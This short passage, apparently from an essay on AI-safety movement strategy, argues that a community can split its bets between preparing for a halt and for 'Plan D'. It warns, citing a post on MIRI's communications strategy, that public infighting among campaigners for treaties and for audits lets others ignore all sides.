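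A community can also hedge in ways that one person cannot. Some members can prepare for a halt while others prepare for Plan D, so that some of their work is useful whichever happens. This works less well if they undermine one another in public. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outside commentator warns that movements often fall into infighting, which gives everyone else an excuse to ignore all sides. Researchers can test rival alignment methods without interfering with one another, but people campaigning for a treaty may be lobbying the same senator as people campaigning for audits.
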